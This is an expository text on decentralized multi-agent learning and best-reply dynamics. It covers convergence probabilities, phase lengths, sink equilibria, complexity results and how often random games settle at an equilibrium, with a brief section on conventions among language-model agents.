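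Errors can eventually make the probabilities quite different from the calculated ones. In the game with conventions A and B, equal inertias and a mismatched start give each convention a probability of one half. Suppose that an agent wrongly abandons A in one phase out of 1,000 but wrongly abandons B in only one out of 10,000, because the difference in cost is easier to detect there. After each error, the pair is mismatched again and is equally likely to settle on either convention. The probability of being at A is still about 49% after 50 phases, but it falls to about 9% after 10,000 and stays near 1/11 in the long run. The analysis of permanent random mistakes concerns these long-run shares.

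Growing phases avoid the endless switching, but they do not by themselves restore the calculated probabilities. Altabaa and colleagues point out that the agents can still converge with different probabilities from those in the formula, because an early error may already have sent them to a different equilibrium. By the union bound, if the error probabilities over all phases, however many, add up to at most 5%, the final probabilities are within five percentage points of the formula. This requires the first phases to be long and the later ones to grow quickly enough.

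### States on a continuous scale

A table of Q-values needs a finite list of states, but positions, speeds and temperatures vary continuously. Altabaa and colleagues therefore quantise the states, which means dividing their range into bins. Each agent then runs Q-learning as if each bin were a single state. With the line-walkers' five levels, for instance, positions 0.14 and 0.36 both count as 0.25, so an agent must take the same action at both.

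The estimates converge to the Q-values of a simplified model in which each bin has the average costs and transition probabilities of the positions inside it. Policies that are optimal in this model are nearly optimal in the real environment if the bins are fine enough. This result requires costs and transition probabilities to vary continuously, so that nearby positions have similar consequences. Agents must also keep returning to every bin and trying every action there.

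Each agent may use its own bins, so two agents can see the same position but learn from different simplified models, and an agent may keep a policy that finer bins would show to be inferior. Altabaa and colleagues call a joint policy a subjective equilibrium if each agent's policy is a best reply according to that agent's own limiting Q-values. They prove that a subjective equilibrium is close to a real one, in that no agent could gain more than a small amount by switching policies, and that this amount goes to zero as the bins get finer.

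The absorption formula also works with these subjective best replies, but it then gives the probability of settling at each subjective equilibrium. A calculation based on the exact costs may therefore use the wrong graph. Dividing the bins finely doesn't guarantee that the agents settle, because the subjective graph still needs a route from every joint policy to an equilibrium. Altabaa and colleagues note that such routes exist if, for example, the true graph has them, every best reply is unique and the bins are fine enough.

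### The line-walkers as learners

Altabaa and colleagues ran 50 trials of their line-walker simulation at each of four phase lengths: 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. They used opposite starting lists and inertias of 0.25 and 0.75, and began each trial at a random position. For each of the first ten phases, they recorded the share of trials in which the two lists matched. They describe the results as support for their theory.

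The ideal process provides a benchmark, which one can calculate from the inertias. The pair settles at each update with probability 0.0625 + 0.5625 = 0.625, so the share of runs that have settled after n updates is 1 − 0.375ⁿ:

| Updates | Settled, by calculation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 85.9% |
| 3 | 94.7% |

Even agents without learning errors would not reproduce these figures exactly in 50 trials. After one update, the standard deviation of the observed share is about seven percentage points. The experiment cannot test the odds of each outcome, because any pair of matching lists counts as a success. Checking the predicted share of one quarter for agent 1's list would require a record of which list the agents settled on.

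The same example shows why phases may have to be very long. While the agents choose opposite actions, their position falls by 0.1 at each step until it reaches the bottom, where it stays. It rises only when exactly one agent's experiment makes the actions match. With an experimentation probability of 0.1, this happens at 9.5% of steps. A calculation that ignores the small noise in the position puts the agents at the middle level for about one step in 8,200 and at the top for one in 650 million. In a phase of 100,000 steps, they would visit the middle level about 12 times and would almost certainly never see the top level unless they started near it.

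If an agent's estimates for both actions at the top level keep the same reset value, the actions look equally good, and its next policy may contain either. With an experimentation probability of 0.5, the agents would be at the top level about once in 150 steps. More experimentation thus speeds up learning, but in games like the climbing game it also distorts what the agents learn.

### How long is long enough?

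The convergence theorems promise that some sufficient phase length exists, without giving it. Gao and colleagues derive an explicit condition for games with finitely many states. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it is enough that

phase length ≥ (C/μ) × (1/((1 − β)⁵ε²) + M/(1 − β)).

Here β is the largest discount factor, and μ is the long-run share of steps that an agent spends on its rarest combination of state and action. M is the mixing time, roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops mattering. The permitted error ε is g/16 when the gap g is small. C is a constant left unspecified in the theorem, so we can use the formula to see how the required number of steps grows, but not to calculate it.

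Halving the gap makes the first term in the brackets four times as large, and raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 makes it 100,000 times as large. The rarest combination often matters most. For the line-walkers with opposite lists and an experimentation probability of 0.1, the rarest combination is the top level with the action that the agent's policy does not choose there, which the agent would try about once in 13 billion steps.

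Gao and colleagues also replace μ and M with bounds that depend only on the game and the experimentation probability ρ. If each of N agents has A actions, and suitable joint actions can take the system from any state to any other within H steps, the first term grows like (A/ρ)^(NH+1) and the second like (A/ρ)^(2NH+1). With four actions, an experimentation probability of 0.1 and H = 1, each additional agent multiplies the first term by 40 and the second by 1,600. The number of agents is in the exponent because the bound assumes that they reach the right joint action only by all choosing their parts of it at the same step through random experiments. Actual requirements can be much lower if the agents' usual policies take them through all the states.

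The number of phases grows quickly too. For a 99% chance with the corridor robots and inertia one half, the formula for learners requires about 7,800 phases, while the p_min bound for the ideal process requires 35 updates. The difference is partly because the formula for learners allows for agents who reach an equilibrium, leave it by mistake and have to find one again.

The experiments of Gao and colleagues needed far less time than such bounds suggest. In their game, two agents move a marker on a three-by-three grid, with one agent controlling vertical moves and the other horizontal moves. Both lose 1 point at every step until the marker reaches the upper-left corner. Each agent has 1,728 policies, so there are almost three million joint policies. The agents experimented with probability 0.4. With phases of only 200 steps, all 50 runs visited an equilibrium at least once when they had 20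 or more phases. The share of phases spent at an equilibrium rose with both the length and the number of phases. A single visit does not show that the agents stayed at an equilibrium, although Gao and colleagues interpret these visits as convergence.

Some equilibria in this game are very poor. If one agent always moves down and the other always moves right, the marker ends up in the opposite corner. Neither agent can bring it to the goal alone, so neither gains by changing its policy, and both lose a point at every step.

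When there are too many states for a table, Gao and colleagues let each agent approximate its Q-values with a weighted sum of a few chosen features of the state and action. The agents may then settle at what the paper calls a linear approximated equilibrium, in which each policy is a best reply according to the approximate values. As with bins, the outcome depends on how the agents represent their environment as well as on the game.

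### Agents with their own timetables

All these results require agents to change policy only at shared times, which is hard to arrange among agents that may not know about each other. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) lets each agent choose its own phase lengths, between T and R × T steps for some fixed ratio R. One agent may then change its policy in the middle of another's phase, so the second agent's estimates will mix observations of the old and new policies.

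The main remedy is a constant step size. If α is 1/n at the nth visit, an estimate in a game with one state and no concern for future costs is a plain average of all the observations in the phase. If another agent changes its policy after 1,000 visits, the outdated observations still make up half of the average 1,000 visits later. With a constant α of 0.08, their weight falls to 0.92⁵⁰, or about 1.5%, after 50 visits. However, the estimates never stop fluctuating, because recent chance events always carry some weight. A smaller α reduces the fluctuations, but the agent takes longer to forget outdated observations.

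The other part of the remedy is inertia, which gives the agents a chance of keeping their policies fixed long enough for everyone's estimates to catch up. Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that in weakly acyclic games, at every sufficiently late step, the joint policy is an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε, provided the step sizes are small enough and T is long enough for those step sizes and for R. The theorem does not guarantee that the agents eventually stay at one equilibrium forever.

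The lower bound on p_min is much smaller when the agents have no common timetable. The proof groups their updates into active periods separated by quiet stretches of at least T/N steps, and each agent can have up to R + 1 chances to change policy in one active period. To follow a best-reply path, the right agent must change policy exactly once in such a period while all the others keep theirs at every chance. For the corridor robots with inertia one half and R = 3, the bound falls from 1/8 to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

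In simulation, the agents did much better. Yongacoglu and colleagues used a game with two states, one cheap and one expensive. In the cheap state, two agents do best to choose matching actions. In the expensive state, matching lowers the immediate cost, but mismatched actions are better overall because they lead back to the cheap state with probability 0.9 instead of 0.25. Each agent drew its phase lengths at random between 5,000 and 15,000 steps and had inertia 0.2. The share of 500 trials at an equilibrium was:

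| Step | Trials at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% |
| 10,000 | 62.0% |
| 20,000 | 72.8% |
| 30,000 | 97.4% |
| 40,000 | 98.4% |

The share then remained above 98%. Most agents had completed only a few phases by step 40,000.

Neither the theorem nor the simulation shows which equilibrium the agents reach, and separate timetables can change those odds even if nobody makes a learning error. Take the two-convention game again, with agent 1 following A, agent 2 following B and inertia one half for both. If they update at the same times, each convention prevails with probability 1/2. Now suppose that agent 1 has phases of 5,000 steps and agent 2 has phases of 15,000. Agent 1 gets two chances to move before agent 2 gets any, and it adopts B at one of them with probability 3/4. Otherwise both have a chance at step 15,000, with the usual four possible results. If x is the probability of ending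 on A, then

x = 1/4 × (1/4 + x/4 + (1 − x)/4) = 1/8.

Agent 1's convention now prevails in only one run in eight, because agent 1 has more opportunities to give it up. Calculating the probabilities for such agents requires a transition table that includes the time left in each agent's phase as well as the joint policy.

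## What can be calculated when there are too many joint policies to list?

Twenty agents with two policies each have 1,048,576 joint policies. The matrix I − Q in the exact formula then has about 10¹² entries and takes up 8.8 terabytes of memory. Inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, because the work grows with the cube of the number of transient joint policies. Adding one more agent multiplies the memory by four and the work by eight.

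Some methods that take less computation than listing every joint policy still give the exact probabilities. Others give a range that is certain to contain them, and simulation gives an estimate with a known margin of error.

### Solving for one equilibrium

Most entries of Q are usually zero. If one agent updates at a time and no best replies tie, each of the 20 agents can move the group to at most one new joint policy. Each row then has at most 21 non-zero entries, and the whole table has at most about 22 million, which a laptop can easily store.

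To find the probabilities for equilibrium j, a computer can start with x = 0 and repeatedly replace x with Rⱼ + Qx. After n rounds, x gives, for every starting joint policy, the probability of settling at j within n updates. Each round needs one multiplication per non-zero entry of Q. More sophisticated solvers need fewer rounds. *Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) cites methods that solve such equations in time almost proportional to the number of non-zero entries.

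This gives the probability of reaching one equilibrium from every start. To find the probabilities of all equilibria from one starting distribution a₀, one can solve y = a₀ + yQ, where y is a row vector of the average number of times the process is at each transient joint policy. Multiplying y by R then gives all the outcome probabilities. Joint policies that updating cannot reach from the chosen start can be left out of the calculation.

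Simultaneous updating makes the table much less sparse. If d agents are dissatisfied at a joint policy and each has one best reply, any subset of them may move, so that policy's row has 2^d non-zero entries. Suppose each of the 20 agents is dissatisfied at half of the joint policies, independently of the others. The average row then has 1.5²⁰ ≈ 3,300 non-zero entries, and the whole table has about 3.5 billion.

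### Merging joint policies

If the 20 agents are interchangeable, we only need to record how many of them use the first policy. This number ranges from 0 to 20, so 21 counts replace more than a million joint policies.

As in the climbing game, merging is exact if all joint policies in a group have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups. Grouping joint policies by counts meets this condition if all agents follow the same updating rule, with the same inertia, and if an agent's best replies depend only on its own policy set and on how many of the others use each policy. Best replies have this property in symmetric games, which *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) defines as games in which all agents have the same actions and the same reward function, and an agent's reward does not depend on which of the others takes which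 action.

Suppose 20 robots choose between conventions A and B, and A works better. A robot's best reply is A if at least 7 of the other 19 follow A, and B otherwise. All robots update simultaneously with inertia 1/2. The count determines what happens next:

| Robots following A | Dissatisfied robots | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | settled on B |
| 1 to 6 | those following A | they settle on B |
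| 7 | all 20 | each robot is equally likely to follow A or B next |
| 8 to 19 | those following B | they settle on A |
| 20 | none | settled on A |

At a count of 7, the next count is therefore the number of heads in 20 tosses of a fair coin. It is 8 or more with probability 0.8684 and 7 again with probability 0.0739. If x is the probability of settling on A from a count of 7, then

x = 0.8684 + 0.0739x,

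which gives x = 0.938. A group that starts at random has the same probability, because its first count is also the number of heads in 20 tosses. One equation has replaced more than a million.

Merging helps most when there are many agents and few policies. With m policies, N interchangeable agents have (N + m − 1)!/(N!(m − 1)!) possible lists of counts:

| Policies per agent | Joint policies of 20 agents | Lists of counts |
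|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,048,576 | 21 |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1,771 |
| 32 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 7.8 × 10¹³ |

Merging joint policies shrinks the calculation less when agents differ. If ten robots have one inertia and ten have another, the calculation must count each type separately, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 combinations. If all 20 inertias differ, every robot is its own type and no joint policies can be merged.

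### Bracketing the answer

An equilibrium is never left once reached, so the probability of having settled there can only rise with time. It can rise by no more than the probability that the group has not settled anywhere. Hence, for any number of updates n,

P(settled at j by n) ≤ P(ending at j) ≤ P(settled at j by n) + P(not settled by n).

If the group has settled at j with probability 0.31 and is still unsettled with probability 0.02, the probability that it eventually settles at j is between 0.31 and 0.33. When there are several equilibria, their probabilities cannot all reach their upper limits, because the same 0.02 is counted in each limit.

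The repeated calculation for one equilibrium gives a lower limit on the probability of settling there when it starts from x = 0, and an upper limit when it starts from x = 1 at every transient joint policy. The two limits meet if the process is certain to settle. Otherwise, the gap between them shrinks only to the probability that the process never settles, unless the larger sink sets also count as outcomes.

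For the 20 robots with a random start, the limits for convention A are as follows:

| Updates | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.681 | 0.949 |
| 10 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
| 15 | 0.937 | 0.938 |

The limits converge sooner if we stop tracking a group as soon as its outcome is certain. Once 8 robots follow A, the group can end only on A, even if the last robot takes another ten updates to switch. The outcome is undecided only when exactly 7 robots follow A. With this rule, the limits on the probability are 0.868 and 0.943 before any update, and 0.937 and 0.938 after two.

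The calculation from a single start involves only the joint policies the group can reach within n updates. If these are still too many, a computer can keep the million most probable ones at each update and count the discarded probability as unsettled. The range becomes wider but remains valid.

### Simulating from random starts

Simulation doesn't require listing the joint policies. A computer draws a starting joint policy, finds each agent's best replies, draws the moves, and repeats the last two steps until the group settles. With three agents, four actions per agent and ten states, the game has 4³⁰ joint policies, but each best reply comes from a single-agent problem with 40 Q-values.

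The share of runs that end at an equilibrium estimates its probability. Hoeffding's bound states how far off this share is likely to be. For n independent runs and a true probability p,

P(the share differs from p by at least ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence the right-hand side must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40)/(2ε²):

| Largest error | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 738 |
| 0.02 | 4,612 |
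| 0.01 | 18,445 |
| 0.001 | about 1.8 million |

The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of joint policies. Estimating the probability of reaching each of 100 equilibria to within 0.02, with 95% confidence in all the estimates together, takes 10,368 runs, because the union bound replaces ln(40) with ln(4,000) in the formula.

An error of 0.02 is too large when estimating a probability of 0.001. An outcome with that probability fails to appear in n runs with probability 0.999ⁿ, so it takes 2,995 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Estimating its probability with a standard error of one tenth of its value takes about 100,000 runs.

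Exact binomial intervals suit rare outcomes better than Hoeffding's bound. Suppose k of n runs end at a given equilibrium. The lower limit of the 95% interval is the probability of reaching that equilibrium for which k or more runs would end there 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the probability for which k or fewer would end there 2.5% of the time. For 3 runs out of 1,000, the interval is about 0.06% to 0.87%. The usual shortcut, adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors, would give a lower limit below zero.

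If none of n runs reaches a particular equilibrium, the 95% confidence interval for its probability goes from zero to 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 0.37% for 1,000 runs. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 3/n. These limits apply to one equilibrium chosen in advance, not to all unseen equilibria together. If a game has 1,000 equally likely equilibria, 1,000 runs miss about 37% of them. The observed shares still add up to 1, so a reader can't tell from the total that any equilibria are missing.

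The number of equilibria that appear exactly once can be used to estimate the total probability of the unseen ones. Each of the n runs is equally likely to have come last, so the probability that the last run finds a new equilibrium equals the expected share of runs whose equilibrium no other run reached. In the example, about 368 of the 1,000 runs would be of this kind, so the next run would have roughly a 37% chance of finding a new equilibrium. If every observed equilibrium has appeared many times, the unseen ones probably have little total probability.

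Discarding runs that have not settled by the time limit favours equilibria that groups reach quickly. In the two-convention game with inertias of 0.25 and 0.75, a quarter of pairs eventually settle on A, but only a tenth of those that settle at the first update do. It is safer to report the share of unfinished runs and apply the bracket to the estimates. For some games no practical time limit is long enough, because a joint policy can be exponentially far from every sink set. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005) show this in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence* with an example from the valid-utility games, in which each agent receives at least what it adds to a shared benefit with diminishing returns.

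### Counting outcomes among language-model agents

The same intervals apply to experiments with real learning agents, which often have few runs. In an experiment by Mu and colleagues, two language-model agents that replied to each other's last choice failed to coordinate in any of the 30 runs. The exact interval for their probability of success is 0 to 11.6%, so the experiment does not rule out that such agents sometimes stop swapping choices and coordinate.

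*Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* describes a study by Ashery and colleagues of which conventions emerge in small populations of language-model agents. In each round, two randomly selected agents independently chose a word from a short list. They received a reward if the words matched and a penalty if they did not. After repeated encounters, the whole population settled on a single word, sometimes one that an individual agent was unlikely to choose. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias.

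These agents differ from best-reply learners in two ways. Each responds to a series of encounters with single partners, whereas a best-reply learner responds to the current policies of all the other agents. A language model is also biased towards particular words, and may not pick the word with the highest expected reward.

When two conventions are equally good, best-reply agents usually amplify their initial leanings. Suppose 20 agents each start with A with probability 0.4, match the majority of the others, and have inertia 1/2. They settle on A in 19% of runs. If A is better and needs only 7 supporters, as for the robots above, the same start leads to A in 74% of runs. A best-reply group can favour a convention that its members were unlikely to choose individually, but in this example that requires unequal rewards. In the language-model experiment, the reward was for matching, so the group's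 preference probably comes from how the models respond to their past encounters.

### Probabilities over sink sets

Hakim and colleagues calculate where a game ends when some of its sink sets have several members. In their model, one agent moves at a time and may switch to any action that increases its reward, with a probability proportional to the gain. The model describes the low-noise limit of the noisy replicator dynamics, in which agents use randomised policies and shift probability towards better actions in small, slightly random steps.

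The size of a reward therefore affects the odds under this rule, but not under best-reply learning. In the climbing game with a uniform start, this rule leads to (a, a) with probability 0.336, almost the same as the 1/3 for best replies. Raising the reward at (a, a) from 11 to a million increases that probability to about 5/9.

Ties are the difficult part. Hakim and colleagues give a move between equally good actions an infinitesimal probability and ask what happens as it goes to zero. Simply deleting these moves could leave agents stuck in places they would eventually leave. Inserting a tiny number makes the equations numerically unreliable. The algorithm instead works on the graph:

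1. Shrink each sink set to a single absorbing point.
2. Find the groups of joint policies, called pseudosinks, that agents can leave only through a tie.
3. Shrink each pseudosink to a point and give it ordinary arrows in place of the ties. Agents stay inside for so long that their entry point no longer matters. If they spend 3/4 of their time at one joint policy and 1/4 at another, and each has one equally likely tie leading out, they leave by the first with probability 3/4.
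4. Look for new pseudosinks, which the new arrows may have created, and repeat until none remain.
5. Delete the remaining ties, which no longer affect the result, and solve the usual linear equations.

The theorem gives a running time of order E^(4/3), where E is the number of arrows, though the abstract describes the algorithm as near-linear. In one example, an equilibrium lies outside every sink set because a tie leads away from it and eventually to a better joint policy. This equilibrium would be absorbing under the updating rules of Altabaa and colleagues.

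The algorithm handles deterministic starts. For randomised starts, Hakim and colleagues simulated the noisy dynamics in random games, varying the numbers of agents and of actions per agent between 2 and 12. They drew starting points, usually uniformly, and ran the process several times from each, with 40 runs per point in one example. They considered a simulation accurate enough once its running distribution was within 1% of its final one in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. They could simulate what they call quite large games on a laptop. However, this criterion compares a simulation only with its own final result, so a simulation can meet it even if no run has reached one of the sink sets.

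It is also uncertain how well sink sets describe the replicator dynamics without noise. Every attractor of these dynamics (a set that nearby paths approach) contains at least one sink set of the graph of improving moves. However, *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) disproves the conjecture that attractors and sink sets correspond one to one, by constructing a two-agent game with two sink sets and only one attractor. Giving the two sets separate probabilities would split a single outcome of the dynamics. The correspondence does hold in potential games and weakly acyclic games. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) adds that a cycle with no arrows leading out is always stable under both best-response and replicator dynamics.

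### Why no shortcut works for every game

Hakim and colleagues prove that a computer can find all sink sets in time nearly proportional to the size of the game's reward table. For each agent and each combination of the others' actions, it is enough to sort the agent's actions by reward and link each one to the next, instead of adding a link for every possible improvement. But the table has an entry for every joint policy, so this doesn't help when the table is too big to write down.

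Large games usually have a description much shorter than a list of their joint policies. For example, a game with three agents, four actions each and ten states needs about 8,300 numbers for its costs and transition probabilities. For many kinds of games with short descriptions, questions about where updating leads are PSPACE-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Most researchers believe that no efficient method exists for these problems.

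In potential games, agents who take turns making best replies always reach an equilibrium, but calculating where they end up can be hard. One example is the congestion game, in which agents choose resources such as roads, and each resource causes more delay as more agents use it. Fabrikant and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium reachable from a given starting point is PSPACE-complete, and that from some starting points every equilibrium is exponentially many moves away. Finding some equilibrium, without requiring that it be reachable from a particular start, can be easier. If all agents travel through a network between the same two points, an efficient algorithm does this by minimising the potential function.

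Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009), in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink equilibria*, examine three questions about games that may cycle:

- Does a given joint policy belong to a sink set? This is PSPACE-complete for congestion games in which agents have different weights or different delays, for valid-utility games, for two-sided markets and for anonymous games. Fabrikant and Papadimitriou had earlier shown PSPACE-hardness for graphical games, where each agent's reward depends only on its neighbours, and for a model of internet routing.
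- Is there a sink set with more than one member? This is PSPACE-complete for the same games that Mirrokni and Skopalik consider in the first question.
- Is there a deterministic equilibrium? This is NP-hard for valid-utility games and two-sided markets, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

The proofs for the first question use agents to simulate a computer running a program. Some agents' actions represent the computer's memory, and other agents' actions represent its internal state and the position it is reading. The rewards force the agents to update in an order that carries out one step of the program per round. If the program halts, the agents reach an equilibrium. If it runs forever, they keep returning to the starting joint policy, which therefore belongs to a sink set. So predicting whether the agents reach an equilibrium is as hard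 as predicting whether the program halts.

Mirrokni and Skopalik conclude that even approximating the long-run probability of a joint policy is hard, because an approximation would have to distinguish zero from a positive number. This argument applies when the error is measured relative to the true probability. An estimate with an absolute error of up to 0.02 need not make that distinction, so the result does not rule out estimating the probability by simulation, though the runs may be exponentially long.

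Merging can stop helping when agents have different reward functions. In anonymous games, each agent's reward depends only on how many agents choose each action, but the reward functions may differ between agents. The problem remains PSPACE-hard for these games even with a fixed number of actions. If the agents were identical and the number of actions were fixed, the number of possible lists of action counts would grow only polynomially with the number of agents.

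Deciding whether the group is certain to settle can be just as hard. In *Best-Response Dynamics Out of Sync*, Engelberg, Fabrikant and colleagues (2013) consider agents who each move with some positive probability at every step, so several may move at once. Determining whether such agents reach an equilibrium with probability 1 from every start is PSPACE-complete. If news of each agent's moves can also be delayed by any amount, no algorithm can determine in every case whether convergence is guaranteed, even for eleven agents.

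These are all worst-case results, proved using elaborately constructed games, and typical games can be far easier. *Finding Pure Nash Equilibria in Large Random Games* (Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong, 2024) proves that in large random games with two actions per agent and some chance of ties, one-at-a-time best replies reach an equilibrium before any trap with high probability. For such families of games, a limit theorem can make it unnecessary to list the joint policies.

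## How often does best-reply updating reach an equilibrium when payoffs are random and unrelated?

The simplest large games to analyse have a single state and independent random rewards. In these games, whether agents reach an equilibrium depends heavily on the order in which they update. Three or more agents taking turns in a fixed rotation almost never reach one if the game is large, but if the next agent to move is chosen at random, they seem to reach one in nearly every large game that has one.

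### What "a fraction of all games" means

Rewards are real numbers, so there are infinitely many games of any given size, and a fraction of them is defined only after choosing a probability distribution. Heinrich and colleagues draw every reward independently from the same continuous distribution, which rules out ties.

An environment is a combination of the other agents' actions. In each environment, an agent's best reply is equally likely to be any of its actions, regardless of its best replies in other environments. All best-reply graphs without ties are therefore equally likely, whichever continuous distribution the payoffs are drawn from. Saying that updating settles "in 30% of games" means that it settles in 30% of these graphs, averaged over starting points. With three agents and two actions each, every agent faces four environments, so the graph consists of 12 best replies with two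 possible values each, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible graphs.

The average number of equilibria is exactly 1. Each joint action is an equilibrium with probability 1/(m₁ × m₂ × … × m_N) when agent i has mᵢ actions, and there are m₁ × m₂ × … × m_N joint actions. In large games the number of equilibria follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1:

| Equilibria in the game | None | One | Two | Three or more |
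|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of large games | 37% | 37% | 18% | 8% |

When payoffs are random and unrelated, the share of games with at least one equilibrium approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the number of agents grows or as at least two agents have more and more actions. Heinrich and colleagues credit this limit to Rinott and Scarsini, who proved it in 2000. No rule that moves only among deterministic joint policies can settle at an equilibrium in a larger share of these games.

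### A rotation that never settles

Heinrich and colleagues give an example with three agents who each choose action 1 or 2. The only equilibrium is 121, meaning that agents 1 and 3 play 1 and agent 2 plays 2. The agents start at 111 and take turns in the order 1, 2, 3:

1. Agent 1 switches, which leads to 211.
2. Agent 2 switches, which leads to 221.
3. Agent 3 switches, which leads to 222.
4. Agent 1 is satisfied and stays.
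5. Agent 2 switches back, which leads to 212.
6. Agent 3 switches back, which leads to 211. Agent 1 is satisfied there too, so the group continues from step 2 and repeats the loop forever.

The agents could leave the loop at 221, where agent 1 would rather play 1, a move that leads straight to the equilibrium. But it is always agent 3's turn at 221, and the agents are no longer there when agent 1's turn comes.

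If a random draw picks the next agent instead, agents 1 and 3 are equally likely to be the first to leave 221, so the group escapes with probability 1/2 each time it reaches 221. The group escapes even under the rotation 1, 3, 2. Agent 1 moves to 211, agent 3 stays, agent 2 moves to 221, and agent 1 then moves to 121.

### Why rotations fail in large games

Let q be the number of environments that the agent with the most actions faces, which is the product of the other agents' numbers of actions. No agent faces fewer. For a fixed rotation of n agents, where n is at least 3, Heinrich and colleagues prove that

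1/(4√n × √q) ≤ P(reaching an equilibrium) ≤ 6n√(log q)/√q.

Both bounds go to zero as q grows. For three agents with 1,000 actions each, q is a million, and the probability lies between 0.014% and 6.7%. With 50 actions each, the upper bound is slightly above 100% and therefore useless.

The argument resembles the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not:

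1. When an agent meets an environment for the first time, its best reply is a fresh random draw. When it meets the same environment again, it must repeat its earlier reply. In a rotation the same agent also moves next, so from then on everything repeats. The group has either settled or entered a loop.
2. The probability that an agent meets only new environments for k rounds is roughly e^(−k²/(2q)) or less. Repetition therefore sets in after about √q rounds, or n√q moves.
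3. After a fresh move, the group is at an equilibrium only if all the other agents happen to be playing best replies too. This has probability at most 1/q.
4. With about n√q moves and a chance of at most 1/q at each, the probability of finding an equilibrium in time is at most about n/√q. The extra factor √(log q) in the theorem allows for runs that take unusually long to repeat.

The first step fails when agents move in a random order. An agent that faces the same environment again still gives the same reply, but a different agent may move next, so the group can leave its earlier path.

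In the simulations, the share of runs that reached an equilibrium depended mainly on q, even in small games. Ten agents with two actions each have q = 512, as do two agents with 512 actions each, for whom the exact probability of reaching an equilibrium is about 8%. Ten agents updating in a fixed rotation should therefore reach an equilibrium in roughly 8% of games, compared with about 63% when they update in random order.

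Heinrich and colleagues also tried orders between these extremes. They took a list with one turn for each of three agents, added some random extra turns, shuffled it, and had the agents follow the resulting order over and over. Longer lists led to an equilibrium more often, but the runs that reached one took more turns on average.

*The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics* (Wiese and Heinrich, 2021) uses a stricter test, counting a game as convergent only if agents who take turns reach an equilibrium from every starting point. The share of convergent games with any given number of equilibria also goes to zero as the number of agents or actions grows.

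### The exact probability for two agents

With two agents who have m actions each, one can follow the path move by move. The opening agent replies to the other's starting action. After that, the agent whose turn it is can do one of three things:

- It keeps its current action, with probability 1/m. Both agents are then playing best replies, so they have reached an equilibrium.
- It returns to an action it used earlier, and the pair is in a loop.
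- It picks an action it has not used, and the process goes on.

The probability of reaching an equilibrium is the sum, over all turns, of the chance that every choice so far was new and the next agent then stays put:

**P = (1/m) × [1 + (1 − 1/m) + (1 − 1/m)² + (1 − 1/m)²(1 − 2/m) + (1 − 1/m)²(1 − 2/m)² + …]**

Each term in the sum has one more factor than the last, and the new factors alternate between the agents. The fraction subtracted from 1 in these factors rises by 1/m after every two factors, because each agent then has one more old action to avoid. The terms reach zero when an agent runs out of new actions. For m = 2 the formula gives 1/2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 7/8, which matches the result of counting the 16 best-reply graphs. Heinrich and colleagues also give a version for agents with different numbers of actions.

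For large m, the probability approaches √(π/m):

| Actions per agent | Game has an equilibrium | Best replies reach one | √(π/m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.5% | 87.5% | above 100% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 77.0% | above 100% |
| 10 | 67.2% | 48.2% | 56.0% |
| 50 | 64.0% | 23.4% | 25.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 5.5% | 5.6% |

With three actions, agents who take turns nearly always find an equilibrium if there is one, but with 1,000 actions they fail in more than nine out of ten games that have one.

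Runs are short in either case. As m grows, the probability that the agents have made only new choices for x√(2m) turns approaches e^(−x²/2). With 50 actions, about 60% of pairs are still making new choices after 10 turns, and about 12% after 20.

With two agents, random turn order is no more likely to reach an equilibrium than strict alternation. If the same agent is drawn twice in a row, the second turn changes nothing, because the agent is already playing its best reply. The pair therefore visits the same joint actions as in strict alternation but takes twice as many turns on average. Which agent moves first can affect the outcome of a particular game, but not the probability over all random games, because the two agents' rewards have the same distribution.

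### How many loops there are

A random two-agent game has few loops. Suppose each agent has m actions, where m is large, and uses ℓ different ones in a loop, with ℓ = 1 being an equilibrium. There are about m^(2ℓ)/ℓ possible loops of this kind, because there are about m^(2ℓ) ordered lists of actions and each loop can be listed from any of ℓ starting points. Each possible loop occurs with probability 1/m^(2ℓ), since all 2ℓ best replies must match it. The average number of these loops is therefore about 1/ℓ.

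With 50 actions per agent, games have an average of one equilibrium and 1.35 longer loops, by exact count. The agents reach an equilibrium only 23% of the time, because on average more starting points lead to a longer loop than to an equilibrium. By symmetry, a random start is equally likely to lead to any of the actions that lie on loops or at equilibria. If a game has one equilibrium and one loop with ten actions per agent, ten elevenths of the starts therefore lead to the loop on average.

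Karelas and colleagues work out the number and length of loops in five kinds of random two-agent game:

- With independent rewards, the two agents' rewards have nothing to do with each other.
- In a symmetric game, the agents have the same rewards after they exchange roles.
- In an antisymmetric game, exchanging roles also reverses the sign of the reward.
- In a zero-sum game, one agent gains what the other loses.
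- A common-interest game is a two-agent team game.

| Kind of game | Average number of equilibria | With 10 actions | Average number of loops and equilibria, for large m | Longest loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1 | ½ log m | of order √m |
| Symmetric | 2 − 1/m | 1.9 | ¾ log m | of order √m |
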